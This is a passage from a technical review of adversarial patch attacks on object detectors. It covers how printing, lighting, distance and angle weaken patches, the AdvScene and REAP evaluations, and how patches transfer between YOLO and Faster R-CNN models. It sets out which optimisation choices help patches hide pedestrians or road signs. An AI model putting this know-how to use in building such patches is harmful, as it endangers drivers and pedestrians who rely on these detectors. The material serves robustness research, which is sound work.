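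A patch can also hide real objects and create false ones at the same time. In *Design and Interpretation of Universal Adversarial Patches in Face Detection*, Yang, Wei and colleagues (2019) optimised patches only to suppress detection of real faces, but the patches came to look like faces themselves. On the easiest photographs, one such patch cut recall from 73.4% to 2.7% and precision from 99.0% to 2.7%. A patch of plain noise in the same place left recall at 54.9%, so most of the drop in recall came from the optimisation. They consider average precision an unfair measure for such patches and report precision and recall separately.

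AP can still distort the results when boxes on the patch are ignored, because it counts a badly fitting box as a miss even though a car might well brake for it. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows images in which AP drops almost to zero although the detector has put a box on at least part of every person. The paper counts an attack as successful only if at least one pedestrian has no box touching them.

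### Hidden people and the score threshold

AP can also understate how many people a patch hides, because it depends on the order of the scores and not on their size. Suppose a detector gives three people "person" scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and gives a lamp post 0.3. If a patch divides all four scores by ten, their order stays the same, and so does AP, as long as the evaluation keeps boxes with very low scores. But a detection system that reports only scores above 0.5 would go from reporting all three people to reporting none.

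Labarbarie and colleagues kept every box that scored above 0.0005. Lee and Kolter give 0.5 as the default for real-time detection with YOLOv3 and also tested their patch at that threshold, where it reduced mean AP from 40.9% to 7.2%. This drop includes the effect of false boxes on the patch, so it does not show how many objects the patch hid.

That leaves the contextual effect of Lee and Kolter's patch uncertain. The 1.8-point loss in the table could mean that the patch hides almost nobody, or that it lowers most scores together without changing their order. Labarbarie and colleagues favour the first reading, and their maps of average "person" probability support it by showing that the patch had little effect on the rest of the image. But a box's final score also depends on objectness, and their objectness maps show the patch attracting most of the candidate boxes. The share of people that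 the detector misses at a threshold someone would use in practice would help settle the question, but that figure is missing.

### Patches optimised for a single corner

The test's biggest weakness is that all three patches stayed in one corner throughout optimisation. This is fair for the patch by Saha and colleagues, who designed it that way. They also suggested that an attacker could paste such a patch on a wall, bumper or billboard, where its position in the camera's view would keep changing. The test gives good reason to doubt that this particular patch would work there.

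It is much less fair for Lee and Kolter's patch, which they had optimised at random positions across the image, also varying its size, rotation and brightness. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), which uses the same attack, calls these random changes an important feature of it. Labarbarie and colleagues removed the variation in position from the optimisation, then measured what happened when the patch moved.

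With this variation, Lee and Kolter's patch removed about 75% of YOLOv3's mean AP at random positions. In the 2022 test, the patch optimised in a fixed corner removed about a third of YOLOv2's "person" AP after it was moved. Both figures include the effect of false boxes. One would expect the patch optimised with variation to lower AP more, but the detectors, images and classes also differ, so the optimisation may not explain the whole gap.

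Liu and colleagues had also reported that position makes no difference to DPatch. Faster R-CNN's mean AP fell from 75.1% to 25.1% with a patch at a fixed position and to 25.5% with one at random positions. But they had also moved the randomly placed patch during optimisation, so they did not test whether a patch made for one corner will work in another, and their finding does not conflict with the 2022 result.

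The move was also close to the largest the image allowed. A patch this big can occupy about 100,000 positions in a 416-pixel image, and the paper covers two. A patch that fails in the opposite corner may still work 50 pixels from where it started, but the results do not show how quickly the effect fades with distance. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) gives an idea of what a full test would involve. It tested ten patches in three sizes against an image classifier, at every second pixel position on 50,000 images, which required more than 100 million runs of the model.

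### How far the low-threat conclusion reaches

All the results come from YOLOv2, a design from 2016, and from one change of parameters. Whether a patch transfers depends on the pair of networks involved. *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection* (2024) reports that patches optimised on larger models tend to transfer better. The results also cover only the "person" class, and other classes can be easier to attack. When Saha and colleagues made a separate patch for each class, the one for people lowered AP by 10.2 points, and 15 of the other 19 caused larger drops. AP fell by almost 50 points for aeroplanes and by 19 for cars.

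The test did not involve a printer or a camera, both of which tend to weaken a patch. A patch that fails without them is unlikely to do better when printed, so the test supports the sceptical conclusion in that respect. But it cannot show how patches behave "in a realistic context", because it did not vary distance, viewing angle or weather, and the paper gives no figures for light.

The closest thing to a physical test of these three attacks is a webcam demonstration by Lee and Kolter. They printed their patch on ordinary paper and held it up in natural light while YOLOv3 ran in real time. The patch suppressed detections of objects it did not touch, including moving ones, but had less influence on objects further away. When it was off to the side, it had to be larger to affect distant objects and failed against the most confident detections. They gave no success rate, so the demonstration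 shows that a contextual effect can survive printing, but not how often it does.

The low-threat conclusion therefore holds best for a patch optimised for one position and one set of network parameters, and meant to make a detector miss people elsewhere in the image. It is weaker for patches optimised over many positions, and it does not cover attackers for whom false alarms are enough.

Labarbarie and colleagues caution that their analysis does not show that all possible patches have little effect, and they name patches that withstand more views and more networks as a goal for future work. Two years later, they made some progress towards this goal with image classifiers. In *Optimal Transport Based Adversarial Patch to Leverage Large Scale Attack Transferability*, Labarbarie, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues (2024) optimised a patch at random positions beside the main object. The patch shifts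 the model's internal features towards those typical of another class, instead of targeting one model's final decision. They filmed a banana, a cup and a keyboard with the printed patch nearby, then tested the videos on classifiers they had not used to design the patch. The better of their two versions produced the attacker's chosen label 29.3% of the time, compared with less than 2% for most earlier patches.

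## Printed patches seen from different distances and angles

A patch that works as an image file still has to pass through a printer and a camera. The printer cannot reproduce all of the patch's colours. The camera then records the printed patch at whatever size, angle and light the scene provides, and adds random noise. Most of the tests in the previous section left out both steps.

### What printing and filming do

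Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, measured how much of its effect a patch loses when it is printed and filmed. For each of five objects (a model car, a stop sign, a bottle, a cup and a potted plant), they made one patch with DPatch, against YOLOv3, and one with a version of Lee and Kolter's attack, against Faster R-CNN. They tested each patch digitally, then printed it as a sticker and filmed the object from half a metre away. The table gives the detector's average confidence in the five objects.

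| Detector | No patch | Digital patch | Printed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.93 |

The printed patches had about a fifth of the digital patches' effect on YOLOv3 and about a quarter of their effect on Faster R-CNN. The difference varied by object. YOLOv3's confidence in detecting the cup fell from 0.97 to 0.24 with the digital patch and to 0.58 with the printed one. Its confidence in detecting the plant fell from 0.81 to 0.25 with the digital patch but rose to 0.87 with the printed one.

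These patches were not very strong even before printing. At a threshold of 0.5, the digital ones would have hidden only the cup and the plant from YOLOv3, and the printed ones would have hidden nothing. The team used the default settings of a software library, and DPatch does not vary the view during optimisation. The experiment therefore shows that two standard attacks lose most of their effect in print, but a patch designed for printing may lose less.

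Colour is part of the reason. Even with a professional printer costing about $35,000, 99.3% of the pixels differed between the digital patches and photographs of the printed copies. That figure counts any difference, however small, and 78% of the pixels also differed between two photographs of an unchanged scene taken 30 seconds apart. The size of the changes is more informative. On the 0 to 255 scale for pixel values, the largest change averaged 221 for the printed patches and 75 for the repeated photographs.

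Biton and colleagues then projected a patch onto the object instead of printing it. They photographed the result, updated the patch from the photograph and repeated the process, so the optimisation included the real light and camera. With a single camera lens, this cut YOLOv3's confidence in the stop sign to 0 and in the car to 0.16, whereas printed stickers left it at 1.00 and 0.96. A patch can therefore work under real light and with a real camera, as long as the attacker can optimise it under those same conditions. The comparison somewhat favours the projector, because it also lit up the area around the patch. The method requires a still object and a place to set up a projector.

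Even these patches depended on viewing angle and distance. In tests on the car, the median fall in confidence was 45% from straight ahead but only 11% and 6% from 20 degrees to either side, although the team optimised a separate patch for each set-up. The patches worked better from farther away, contrary to what most studies find. The median fall was under 1% at half a metre and 77% at 1.5 metres. Beyond 1.5 metres, YOLOv3 did not detect the car even without a patch, so the attack worked best where the detector was already close to failing.

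### Size, rotation and coloured light

Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, changed one condition at a time to see which ones matter. They printed Lee and Kolter's patch on ordinary paper and placed it in an indoor scene with a few objects, such as a cup, a tennis racket and a picture of a person. They also made the same changes digitally and compared YOLOv3's mean AP.

Size and rotation had similar effects in both versions, though the digital patch was stronger throughout. Larger patches suppressed more detections. The patch still worked when tilted up to about 40 degrees, either sideways or up and down, but stopped working when the team turned it more than 20 degrees in its own plane, like a picture hanging crooked. Turning a patch this way does not make it look smaller, so reduced visible area cannot explain the failure.

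The printed patch had no effect in a bright room because the team had fixed the camera's exposure, so the image was overexposed. Bright areas reached the highest value the camera can record, which erased the colour differences between them. Brightening the picture digitally made no difference to the digital patch.

But bright light does not protect against every patch. The team also tested a patch that overlaps its target, this time against YOLOv5. As the light rose from 4 to 61 lux, YOLOv5's confidence in detecting the person fell from 0.63 to 0.01, so the patch worked better in brighter light. Brighter light had the opposite effect for the tennis racket, which the patch hid completely at 6 lux but YOLOv5 detected with a confidence of 0.71 at 61 lux.

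The largest gap between physical and digital results came from coloured light. Schack and colleagues lit the scene with a coloured lamp, then trained a small neural network to find the digital changes in hue, brightness, contrast and saturation that best imitated the result. With the patch in place, YOLOv3's mean AP was 0.40 under the real lamp and 0.14 in the digital imitation, which they report as a difference of about 64%. The exact size of this gap is unreliable because it comes from a single pair of images and the network was trained on only 23 photographs. The results across the whole range of hues are better evidence. The printed patch failed under light from blue to purple, while digital changes of hue disturbed the patch only slightly, and at different hues.

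A likely reason is that ink can only reflect the light that falls on it. Under a blue lamp, red and yellow ink both look dark, so the contrast between them disappears. A digital change of hue turns them into two other colours that are still distinct. An attacker who varies colours digitally during optimisation is therefore optimising the patch for a different change from the one that coloured light produces.

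Printing can change which attack works best. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) attacked a YOLOv3 model trained to find cars from above. They put one patch on a car's roof and laid another in strips on the ground around the car, relying on a contextual effect. In digital tests, the strips lowered the objectness score by 86% on average, compared with 73% for the roof patch.

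The team then printed the roof patch and the strips and filmed parked cars from a height of about 40 metres. In two sets of measurements in sunlight, the score with the roof patch was 25% and 29% of the score without a patch. With the strips it was 43% and 75%, so the roof patch was now more effective. Woo and Lee attribute this to its more consistent visibility. The strips were only 20 centimetres wide, so their pattern covers few pixels when filmed from that height.

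Woo and Lee also conclude that simulating rain, fog and snow during optimisation does not help, but their digital results are mixed. Patches optimised with simulated weather lowered objectness less than those optimised without it, but lowered mean AP more in every placement tested. With the roof patch, for example, mean AP was 4.1% when the optimisation included simulated weather and 6.0% when it did not.

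### How AdvScene rebuilds a scene

Physical tests take a lot of work, so they often cover few views. The physical test in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) covered four conditions, with the camera 40 to 54 centimetres from a bottle and at most 10 degrees off centre. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) describes a more thorough test, with 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle, and reports good tolerance to common poses and camera positions. Even so, photographing each new patch from thousands of positions is impractical.

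AdvScene, the system by Yuan and Zhang, replaces most of the photographs with a 3D model of a real place. They photograph the scene without a patch from many positions and build the model from the pictures using 3D Gaussian splatting. This technique represents the scene as a cloud of soft-edged, coloured blobs, each with its own position, size and opacity. To draw the scene from a new position, the software projects the blobs onto an image and blends them.

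They then choose one picture, the anchor view, and optimise an ordinary flat patch for an object in it. By default, the patch covers 20% of the object. Moving this patch into the model is difficult because a single picture does not determine depth, so blobs floating in front of a sign could reproduce the anchor view perfectly but look wrong from every other viewpoint.

AdvScene deals with this by recolouring the blobs already on the object's surface and adding a dense layer of new ones for the fine detail. It estimates the plane of the surface and lets the new blobs move only slightly away from it. It also penalises changes outside the patch, in the anchor view and in other views. Without the new blobs, the average error in the patch area rose from 0.127 to 0.333.

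From then on the patch stays fixed and only the camera moves. If $\theta$ stands for one viewing condition, $\Theta$ for all the conditions under study, and $S(\theta)$ is 1 when the attack succeeds and 0 when it fails, the operational envelope is

$$\mathcal{E}=\{\theta\in\Theta \mid S(\theta)=1\}$$

Each $\theta$ combines the camera's lens settings, the direction it points and its position relative to the object. Yuan and Zhang estimate the envelope by sampling many conditions and calculating a success rate for each group of similar conditions.

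### Success by distance and angle

To check the 3D model against real photographs, the researchers printed patches and attached them to seven objects: three road signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder. They photographed the objects from many positions, worked out where the camera had been for each photo, and rendered the model from the same place. For comparison, they used a method closer to common practice, warping the flat patch to fit each view and pasting it onto a picture of the clean scene. An attack counted as successful if an image classifier gave the label the attacker had chosen.

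| Distance | Angle | Printed patch | Pasted patch | AdvScene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 0–15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| | 15–45° | 30.2% | 57.7% | 31.7% |
| | Over 45° | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| 1–3 m | 0–15° | 60.7% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| | 15–45° | 49.0% | 47.2% | 53.4% |
| | Over 45° | 66.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
| Over 3 m | 0–15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
| | 15–45° | 20.2% | 8.3% | 34.8% |
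| All | All | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |

Seen from the front, the printed patches worked about equally well at any distance up to 3 metres, but beyond that their success rate fell by more than half. Within 1 metre, the success rate fell from 62.6% to 0.2% as the camera moved round to the side.

However, at 1 to 3 metres the steepest views had the highest success rate in the table. Yuan and Zhang do not explain this. The mix of objects may be responsible, because the table combines results for all seven and does not show how many photographs of each are in each row. If most of the steep views at that distance showed an object whose patch worked well, the rate would be high whatever the effect of the angle. So the 0.2% does not establish that steep angles generally stop a patch from working.

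A patch pasted into an image can give misleading results at steep angles. A real patch looks narrower as the camera moves to the side. It appears half as wide at 60 degrees as it does from the front, and about a quarter as wide at 75 degrees, so the camera has far fewer pixels in which to record the pattern. According to Yuan and Zhang, a pasted patch keeps the front-facing appearance that a real one would lose. The pasted patch succeeded 59.9% of the time in the close, steep views, so a study that relied on pasting would have reported a serious threat where there was almost none.

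Pasting overstated success in two of the eight rows, both at distances within 1 metre and angles beyond 15 degrees, and understated it in the other six. Lowering every figure a little therefore cannot correct results from pasted patches.

The practice is still common. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, tested patches on 11 person detectors by digitally pasting a square onto the middle of the person in each image. They explain that "physical" refers to "the threat model rather than the evaluation medium". Their attack made YOLO11s miss the person in 78% of the test images where it had found them with a plain grey square in place of the patch. This result is useful for comparing models, but it does not measure how often a printed patch would work on someone walking past a camera.

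### What the 99.3% agreement means

Yuan and Zhang report that AdvScene agrees with the physical results by 99.3%. They calculate this as

$$\text{agreement}=1-\lvert \text{ASR}_{\text{rendered}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{physical}}\rvert$$

With the overall rates in the table, this gives 1 − |0.460 − 0.453| = 0.993, or 99.3%. But the calculation compares two averages, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. AdvScene was 4 points too low in close frontal views and more than 17 points too high in frontal views beyond 3 metres. The pasted patch scores 93.5% by the same measure, even though it was off by 60 points in one row.

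The mean absolute error across the eight rows is 6.3 points for AdvScene and 19.0 for pasting. AdvScene is clearly better, but 99.3% is not the accuracy to expect for any particular view. Even 100% agreement within a row would not mean that the same images had fooled the classifier, because the printed patch could work in five of ten positions and the rendered patch in the other five.

Yuan and Zhang suspect that the errors beyond 3 metres arise because the object covers few pixels, so small mistakes in the model or the camera position matter more. They therefore focus the rest of their analysis on nearer views.

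The check used a Vision Transformer, which is an image classifier, not an object detector, so the physical results do not show how accurately AdvScene predicts whether a detector will miss a sign.

### Traffic signs seen from a car

Yuan and Zhang then used AdvScene to attack detectors in 59 reconstructed scenes from CO3D, a collection of everyday objects filmed from all sides, and 28 driving scenes with traffic signs from Waymo's public dataset. In the driving scenes, the patch had to make a detector miss the sign. They rendered 2,457 views of each scene and subtracted the detector's miss rate without the patch from its miss rate with it.

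The patches worked in some views of the traffic signs, but as the camera moved, their effect faded faster than it did on the everyday objects. The signs were smaller, the backgrounds were more complex, and the angles were often steeper.

The envelopes were also asymmetric around the anchor view. A car sees a roadside sign from one side, and the anchor view was not frontal. Moving the camera one way from that position gives a more frontal view of the sign, while moving it the same distance the other way makes the view steeper or pushes the sign towards the edge of the picture. The risk on the road therefore depends on where along the car's path the patch works, which a single tolerance such as "30 degrees either way" would not show.

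YOLOv8 and the transformer detector RT-DETR responded differently to the same camera movements. A patch can be about equally effective against both in the anchor view and then fail against one sooner as the view changes. Yuan and Zhang suggest, but did not test, that YOLOv8 depends more on local texture near the sign, while RT-DETR relates parts of the whole image to each other and may rely more on context.

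These results are weaker evidence about a passing car than the number of views suggests. Yuan and Zhang varied nine things, such as distance, sideways position and zoom, but only one at a time, starting from the anchor view each time. When a car drives past a sign, the distance, the angle and the sign's place in the picture all change together. A patch might work under each of these changes separately and fail when they combine. Most views of a road sign from a car are also from more than 3 metres away, where AdvScene overestimated the success of the printed patches by about 15 to 17 points.

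### Which training methods widen the envelope

AdvScene can also show which techniques help a patch keep working as the camera moves. Yuan and Zhang optimised patches with different settings, placed each patch in the same reconstructed scenes, and compared the results. These tests used the CO3D objects and a classifier.

EOT, the averaging over random views, made by far the biggest difference. Without it, the patches almost never worked away from the anchor view. A weak version, with rotations of up to 5 degrees and size changes of up to 5%, helped only slightly. A stronger version, with rotations of up to 20 degrees and sizes from 0.7 to 1.25 times the original, greatly widened the range of views at which the patches worked. Extending the rotations to 30 degrees and the sizes to 0.6 to 1.4 times the original brought no consistent gain.

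Nearly all of the benefit came from the geometric changes: cropping, perspective, rotation, position and size. Patches optimised only for blur, noise and image compression, or only for lower camera resolution, hardly worked outside the anchor view. Patches optimised for every kind of change were somewhat more tolerant of distance than those optimised for geometric changes alone.

Varying the weight of the printability term from zero to five times its usual value barely changed the range of distances and angles at which the patches worked. The smoothness term helped a little at some distances. Larger patches succeeded more often, but they still failed when the camera was too far away or too far to the side.

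The patches in this comparison were never printed, because AdvScene copies their colours directly from the digital file. The comparison therefore cannot show whether the printability term, which prevents unprintable colours, helps with printed patches. The term may still reduce the loss of colour that Biton and colleagues measured.

The envelopes also describe rather specialised patches, because Yuan and Zhang optimised each one for a single picture of a single scene. When they moved a patch to an object of the same kind in another scene, such as from one book to another, it worked hardly more often than no patch. The attackers in the 2018 stop-sign experiments optimised over many backgrounds or positions, and a similar attacker today could probably produce a patch with a wider envelope. AdvScene's method does not rule out testing such patches, but the published curves do not cover them.

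### Realistic light on 14,000 road signs

AdvScene examines a few scenes from many positions. In *REAP*, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023) instead collected 14,651 road signs from street photographs, and nearly every sign appears in only one photograph. For each sign, they worked out how to warp a digital patch to lie flat on the surface and how to match its colours to the light in the photograph.

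The lighting step is a simple formula. If $P$ is a pixel value in the patch, its value in the photograph becomes

$$P_{\text{relit}}=\alpha P+\beta$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the contrast and $\beta$ the brightness. The team estimates both by comparing the sign in the photograph with a standard picture of that sign. For example, if black appears as 0.1 and white as 0.5 on a shaded sign, on a scale from 0 to 1, then $\alpha$ is 0.4 and $\beta$ is 0.1, so the patch keeps only 40% of its contrast. The team compared several methods on 44 pairs of real photographs, with and without a printed patch, and chose the ones whose results came closest to the real patches.

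They then attacked three detectors they could fully inspect. They compared REAP with a simpler test that put a patch on a computer-drawn sign and pasted the sign onto photographs. An attack succeeded if the detector found the sign without the patch but missed or mislabelled it with the patch. The figures below are for a version of REAP that groups signs into 11 classes by shape and size.

| Patch size | Test | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
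|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 inches | Simple | 73.1% | 88.6% | 56.9% |
| | REAP | 39.2% | 38.9% | 28.0% |
| 10 × 20 inches | Simple | 88.3% | 91.1% | 72.6% |
| | REAP | 56.1% | 52.8% | 38.4% |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | Simple | 99.6% | 100.0% | 96.4% |
| | REAP | 82.0% | 86.1% | 83.5% |

For the smallest patch, the simple test roughly doubled the apparent success rate. It also did not reliably predict which types of sign would be easier to attack in REAP. The team optimised the patches for the simple test on drawn signs and those for REAP on photographs, so the difference in success rates reflects both a harder test and a harder optimisation.

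Hingun and colleagues conclude that patch attacks "may present a smaller threat than previously believed". Their results support this for small patches, but the largest patches still defeated every detector on more than 80% of the signs. By their own account, these are about the size used in earlier stop-sign attacks. They argue that such patches are conspicuous enough to draw attention. That may lead someone to remove the patch sooner, but it doesn't protect the cars that pass before then.

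They also retrained the detectors on images with patches, a defence called adversarial training. This cut the smallest patch's success rate to 5.1% against Faster R-CNN and 0.1% against DINO. The largest patch still succeeded on 53.6% of signs against the retrained Faster R-CNN, but on only 4.3% against the retrained DINO. On the full version of REAP, which has 100 classes of sign, the retrained DINO missed fewer signs with patches than without them. The team suspects that DINO had partly learned to recognise the patches, and wants more research before relying on the result.

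REAP and AdvScene seem to disagree about whether lighting or geometry matters more. In REAP, leaving out the lighting step raised the attack's success by 23 points on YOLOF and 14 on Faster R-CNN, a larger effect than simplifying the geometry. AdvScene found geometry decisive, but it did not vary the lighting in its scenes, so its results cannot show that lighting matters less. The papers also measured different things. REAP measured how inaccurate a test becomes when it ignores lighting, while AdvScene measured which changes an attacker should include in the optimisation.

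Adding more colour changes to the optimisation may not help an attacker compensate for lighting. When Hingun and colleagues randomly varied the patch's colours during optimisation, the share of signs that Faster R-CNN missed stayed between 15% and 16%. The street photographs used to optimise the patch may already have contained enough variation in light. Random colour changes may also be a poor substitute for real ones, such as those in the coloured-lamp experiment.

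### Patches that survive rescaling

The fine detail of a patch blurs together at a distance. The smoothness term encourages gradual colour changes but does not produce large areas of a single colour, which would blur less.

Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, built the patch out of such areas. At every step of the optimisation, an algorithm groups pixels that are close together and similar in colour, and gives each group its average colour. To decide which group a pixel belongs to, it measures

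$$D=\sqrt{\omega D_s^2+D_c^2}$$

where $D_s$ is the distance between the pixel and the centre of the group, $D_c$ is the difference in colour, and $\omega$ sets how much position counts. The team worked out how a change in each pixel affects the grouped patch, so the optimiser can adjust the shapes of the areas as well as their colours.

In digital tests on photographs of pedestrians, the best of these patches reduced YOLOv2's AP to 16%, compared with 25% for the patch by Thys and colleagues and 92% for random noise. Grouping the pixels only after the optimisation was less effective, leaving AP at 31%. Bagley and colleagues also made their own patch by Thys and colleagues' method, but without the printability term. It left AP at 45%, 20 points higher than the published patch did. Dropping the printability term removes a restriction, which should not make a digital attack weaker, so much of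 that difference may come from how each team ran the optimisation. The best patch's 9-point gain over the published patch is less than half as large.

The physical tests used a screen to show the patches in front of life-size cardboard figures of celebrities, so that several patches could be compared in exactly the same position. Distances ranged from 2 to 9 metres, and angles went up to 45 degrees to either side. The new patches usually lowered YOLOv2's score more than the older one did. All the patches tended to have less effect as distance increased, though with sudden jumps from one distance to the next. Some patches still worked at the steepest angles, which is another reason not to treat the 0.2% from AdvScene as a general rule.

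A screen gives off its own light and needs no ink, so these tests avoided the printer's colour loss and some effects of room lighting. The figures also stood still. When real people carried the patches and moved around, both the new patch and the older one failed in most of the positions the team tried.

In all of these physical tests, the attacker had optimised the patch on the same detector it had to fool. Bagley and colleagues also ran physical tests of their patches against other detectors, but write that the results "were not good enough to be reported".

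## Patches carried from one convolutional detector to another

Attackers rarely know which detector they face, because they can't tell from a camera what software processes its images, and the owner may have trained the model privately. An attacker who can submit images and see the results could improve a patch by trial and error, but Cao and colleagues point out that this takes many queries and can raise alarms. Someone who only walks past the camera never sees the detector's output. The attacker therefore usually has to optimise the patch on a surrogate detector and hope that it transfers to the target. In Bagley and colleagues' physical tests, patches transferred poorly.

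### Why a patch can fail on another detector

Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) explain in *Making an Invisibility Cloak* that hundreds or thousands of candidate boxes can overlap a single person. Each detector places these boxes differently, so a patch that suppresses all of them on one detector may miss some on another. YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN start from anchors, preset box shapes that the network adjusts to fit the object, while YOLOv8 and YOLOv10 don't use anchors. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) suggest in *DePatch* that Faster R-CNN and its relatives are harder to fool because they produce many more candidate boxes than YOLO models, and so have more chances to find the person.

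Networks also learn different internal features, and the optimiser uses whichever ones lower the surrogate's score. When Wu and colleagues held a printed patch upside down, it performed poorly, although its colours and shapes were unchanged. The patch seems to have relied on specialised behaviour of the detector, which another network may not share.

Attacks transferred better between models whose training data overlapped more, according to earlier work cited in *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection* (Bayer, Münch and colleagues, 2024).

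Still, a patch can remain effective when only the detector's parameters change. Saha and colleagues' contextual patch lost almost all its effect on another YOLOv2, but Wu and colleagues' patch, optimised on YOLOv2, also worked on a copy they had retrained from scratch. It lowered AP for people to 7.5% on the copy and 10.7% on the original, while a plain grey patch left the copy at 47.1%. Placement may explain why the two patches differed, because Wu and colleagues' patch was on the person and Saha and colleagues' was in a corner of the image.

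### Patches from 28 detectors

In a much broader test, Bayer, Münch and colleagues optimised ten patches on each of 28 real-time detectors and tried all 280 on every detector. The detectors were YOLO models (YOLOv7, v8, v9, v10 and YOLO-NAS) and a group of RT-DETR transformers.

They largely followed the method of Thys and colleagues, using training images from INRIA Person, a collection of pedestrian photographs. To test each patch, they pasted it onto the centre of the person, with sides three-quarters as long as the shorter side of the person's bounding box. A patch this size covers about 22% of a box that is 2.5 times as tall as it is wide. They measured how far mean AP fell from its level without a patch, and repeated the test with patches of noise and plain grey.

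Patches from larger models usually transferred better than those from smaller models of the same family. The patches that transferred best came from the large YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 models, which were also among the hardest to fool with patches from other families. Patches from YOLO-NAS and the two smallest YOLOv8 models transferred poorly.

Patches from almost every other detector family harmed YOLO-NAS more than patches optimised on YOLO-NAS itself, although one might expect a patch to work best on the detectors most similar to its surrogate. Some networks therefore seem to be poor surrogates, whatever the target. A company also can't conclude that its detector is safe just because a patch optimised directly on it fails.

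The noise control had a negligible effect on the INRIA test images, which supports the results there. On COCO images, noise alone lowered mean AP much more, so some of the drop there comes from covering part of the person. The paper shows the results as shades in a heat map, so the ranking of the surrogates is easier to read than the size of the differences.

Transfer would probably be harder in practice than in this study, because the patches were never printed or photographed and all 28 detectors were trained on COCO. A detector trained on a company's own images would have less in common with the attacker's surrogate model.

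*Detecting Aimbot Cheaters in MOGs* (2026) optimised patches on YOLO11m and found that larger ones generally transferred better to YOLO12m and YOLO26m.

An attacker may be able to make patches that transfer better by optimising them on a surrogate trained to resist patches. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) retrained YOLOv10 on images containing patches, optimised new patches on the retrained model, and repeated the cycle several times. They then tested the patches digitally on 21 ordinary detectors from YOLOv9 to YOLOv12, with grey patches as a control. When each retraining used only the latest patches, those from the second cycle transferred clearly better than those from the first. Patches from later cycles tended to transfer less well, perhaps because the retrained models had become too unlike ordinary ones.

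### Old patches on newer YOLO models

Many well-known patches were optimised on YOLOv2, which is now about ten years old. *AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such patches still work on newer models. It used patches that earlier teams had released and added a new one, also optimised on YOLOv2, that covers most of a person's clothing. The table gives each detector's recall for four of the eight patches. T-SEA is a 2023 method designed for transfer between detectors, and AdvReal is a more recent one that simulates wrinkles and lighting on clothes.

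| Patch | YOLOv8n | YOLOv10n | YOLOv12n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues | 92.0% | 96.7% | 95.4% |
| T-SEA | 95.4% | 97.6% | 94.7% |
| AdvReal | 82.9% | 85.9% | 92.6% |
| AdvSerial | 63.8% | 67.1% | 92.4% |

Among the earlier patches, only AdvReal brought recall below 90% on any of the three detectors, YOLOv8n, YOLOv10n and YOLOv12n. The patch by Thys and colleagues hid 53% of people from YOLOv2, but only 8% from YOLOv8n and about 3% from YOLOv10n. AdvSerial hid 90% of people from YOLOv2, 36% from YOLOv8n, 33% from YOLOv10n and 8% from YOLOv12n.

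Even the 8% for YOLOv12n may not be due to the pattern. The cross-model test had no control, but in the same paper, plain white, grey and random patches hid 13% to 17% of people from YOLOv2 and about 6% from Faster R-CNN. The YOLOv12n result is therefore no evidence that the pattern does more than cover the person. YOLOv12 also uses attention in its main network, so it is not purely convolutional, but a test of one small model cannot show whether attention protected it.

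The better results on YOLOv8n and YOLOv10n need some caution too, because these are the smallest versions of each model, and Bayer, Münch and colleagues found that larger YOLOv10 models were more resistant to patches. Huang and colleagues report conflicting figures for Faster R-CNN. One table lists a 79% success rate for their YOLOv2 pattern, but their discussion of transfer gives a range of 4% to 30% for patterns from YOLO models.

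The test is also weak evidence of what an attacker could do today. Huang and colleagues used YOLOv2 as the surrogate because it was the only target for which all the earlier teams had released a patch. An attacker who expects a modern detector can use a modern surrogate instead. The results show that the older published patches work poorly on newer detectors, but YOLOv8 and YOLOv10 may still be vulnerable to new ones.

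### Optimising on several detectors at once

If a patch exploits the peculiarities of one network, an obvious remedy is to make it fool several networks together. Wu and colleagues did this in 2019 by adding up the losses from all the detectors in a group, or ensemble:

$$L_{\text{ens}}(p)=\mathbb{E}_{x,t}\sum_{j}\sum_{i}\max\big\{S_i^{(j)}\big(A(p,x,t)\big)+1,\;0\big\}^2$$

Here $S_i^{(j)}$ is the score that detector $j$ gives to candidate box $i$, with a positive score meaning that the box contains a person. A box with a score of 2 adds 9 to the loss, a box with a score of 0 adds 1, and a box at −1 or below adds nothing. The optimiser therefore mainly lowers the highest remaining scores.

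The team optimised one patch on YOLOv2, one on a version of Faster R-CNN, and one on both. The table gives AP for detecting people with YOLOv3 and another version of Faster R-CNN, which the team had not used to optimise any of the patches.

| Patch | Other Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7% | 81.6% |
| Plain grey | 45.9% | 65.6% |
| Optimised on YOLOv2 | 21.1% | 18.1% |
| Optimised on Faster R-CNN | 20.9% | 40.2% |
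| Optimised on both | 20.0% | 39.0% |

All three patches transferred far better than the grey control. The joint patch, optimised on two detectors, beat the single-detector patches by only about one point on Faster R-CNN, and on YOLOv3 it did much worse than the patch from YOLOv2 alone. Even a patch optimised on three detectors, including YOLOv3 itself, left YOLOv3 with an AP of 29.8%. Optimising a patch against several detectors may remove features that work especially well on one of them, and the target may share those features.

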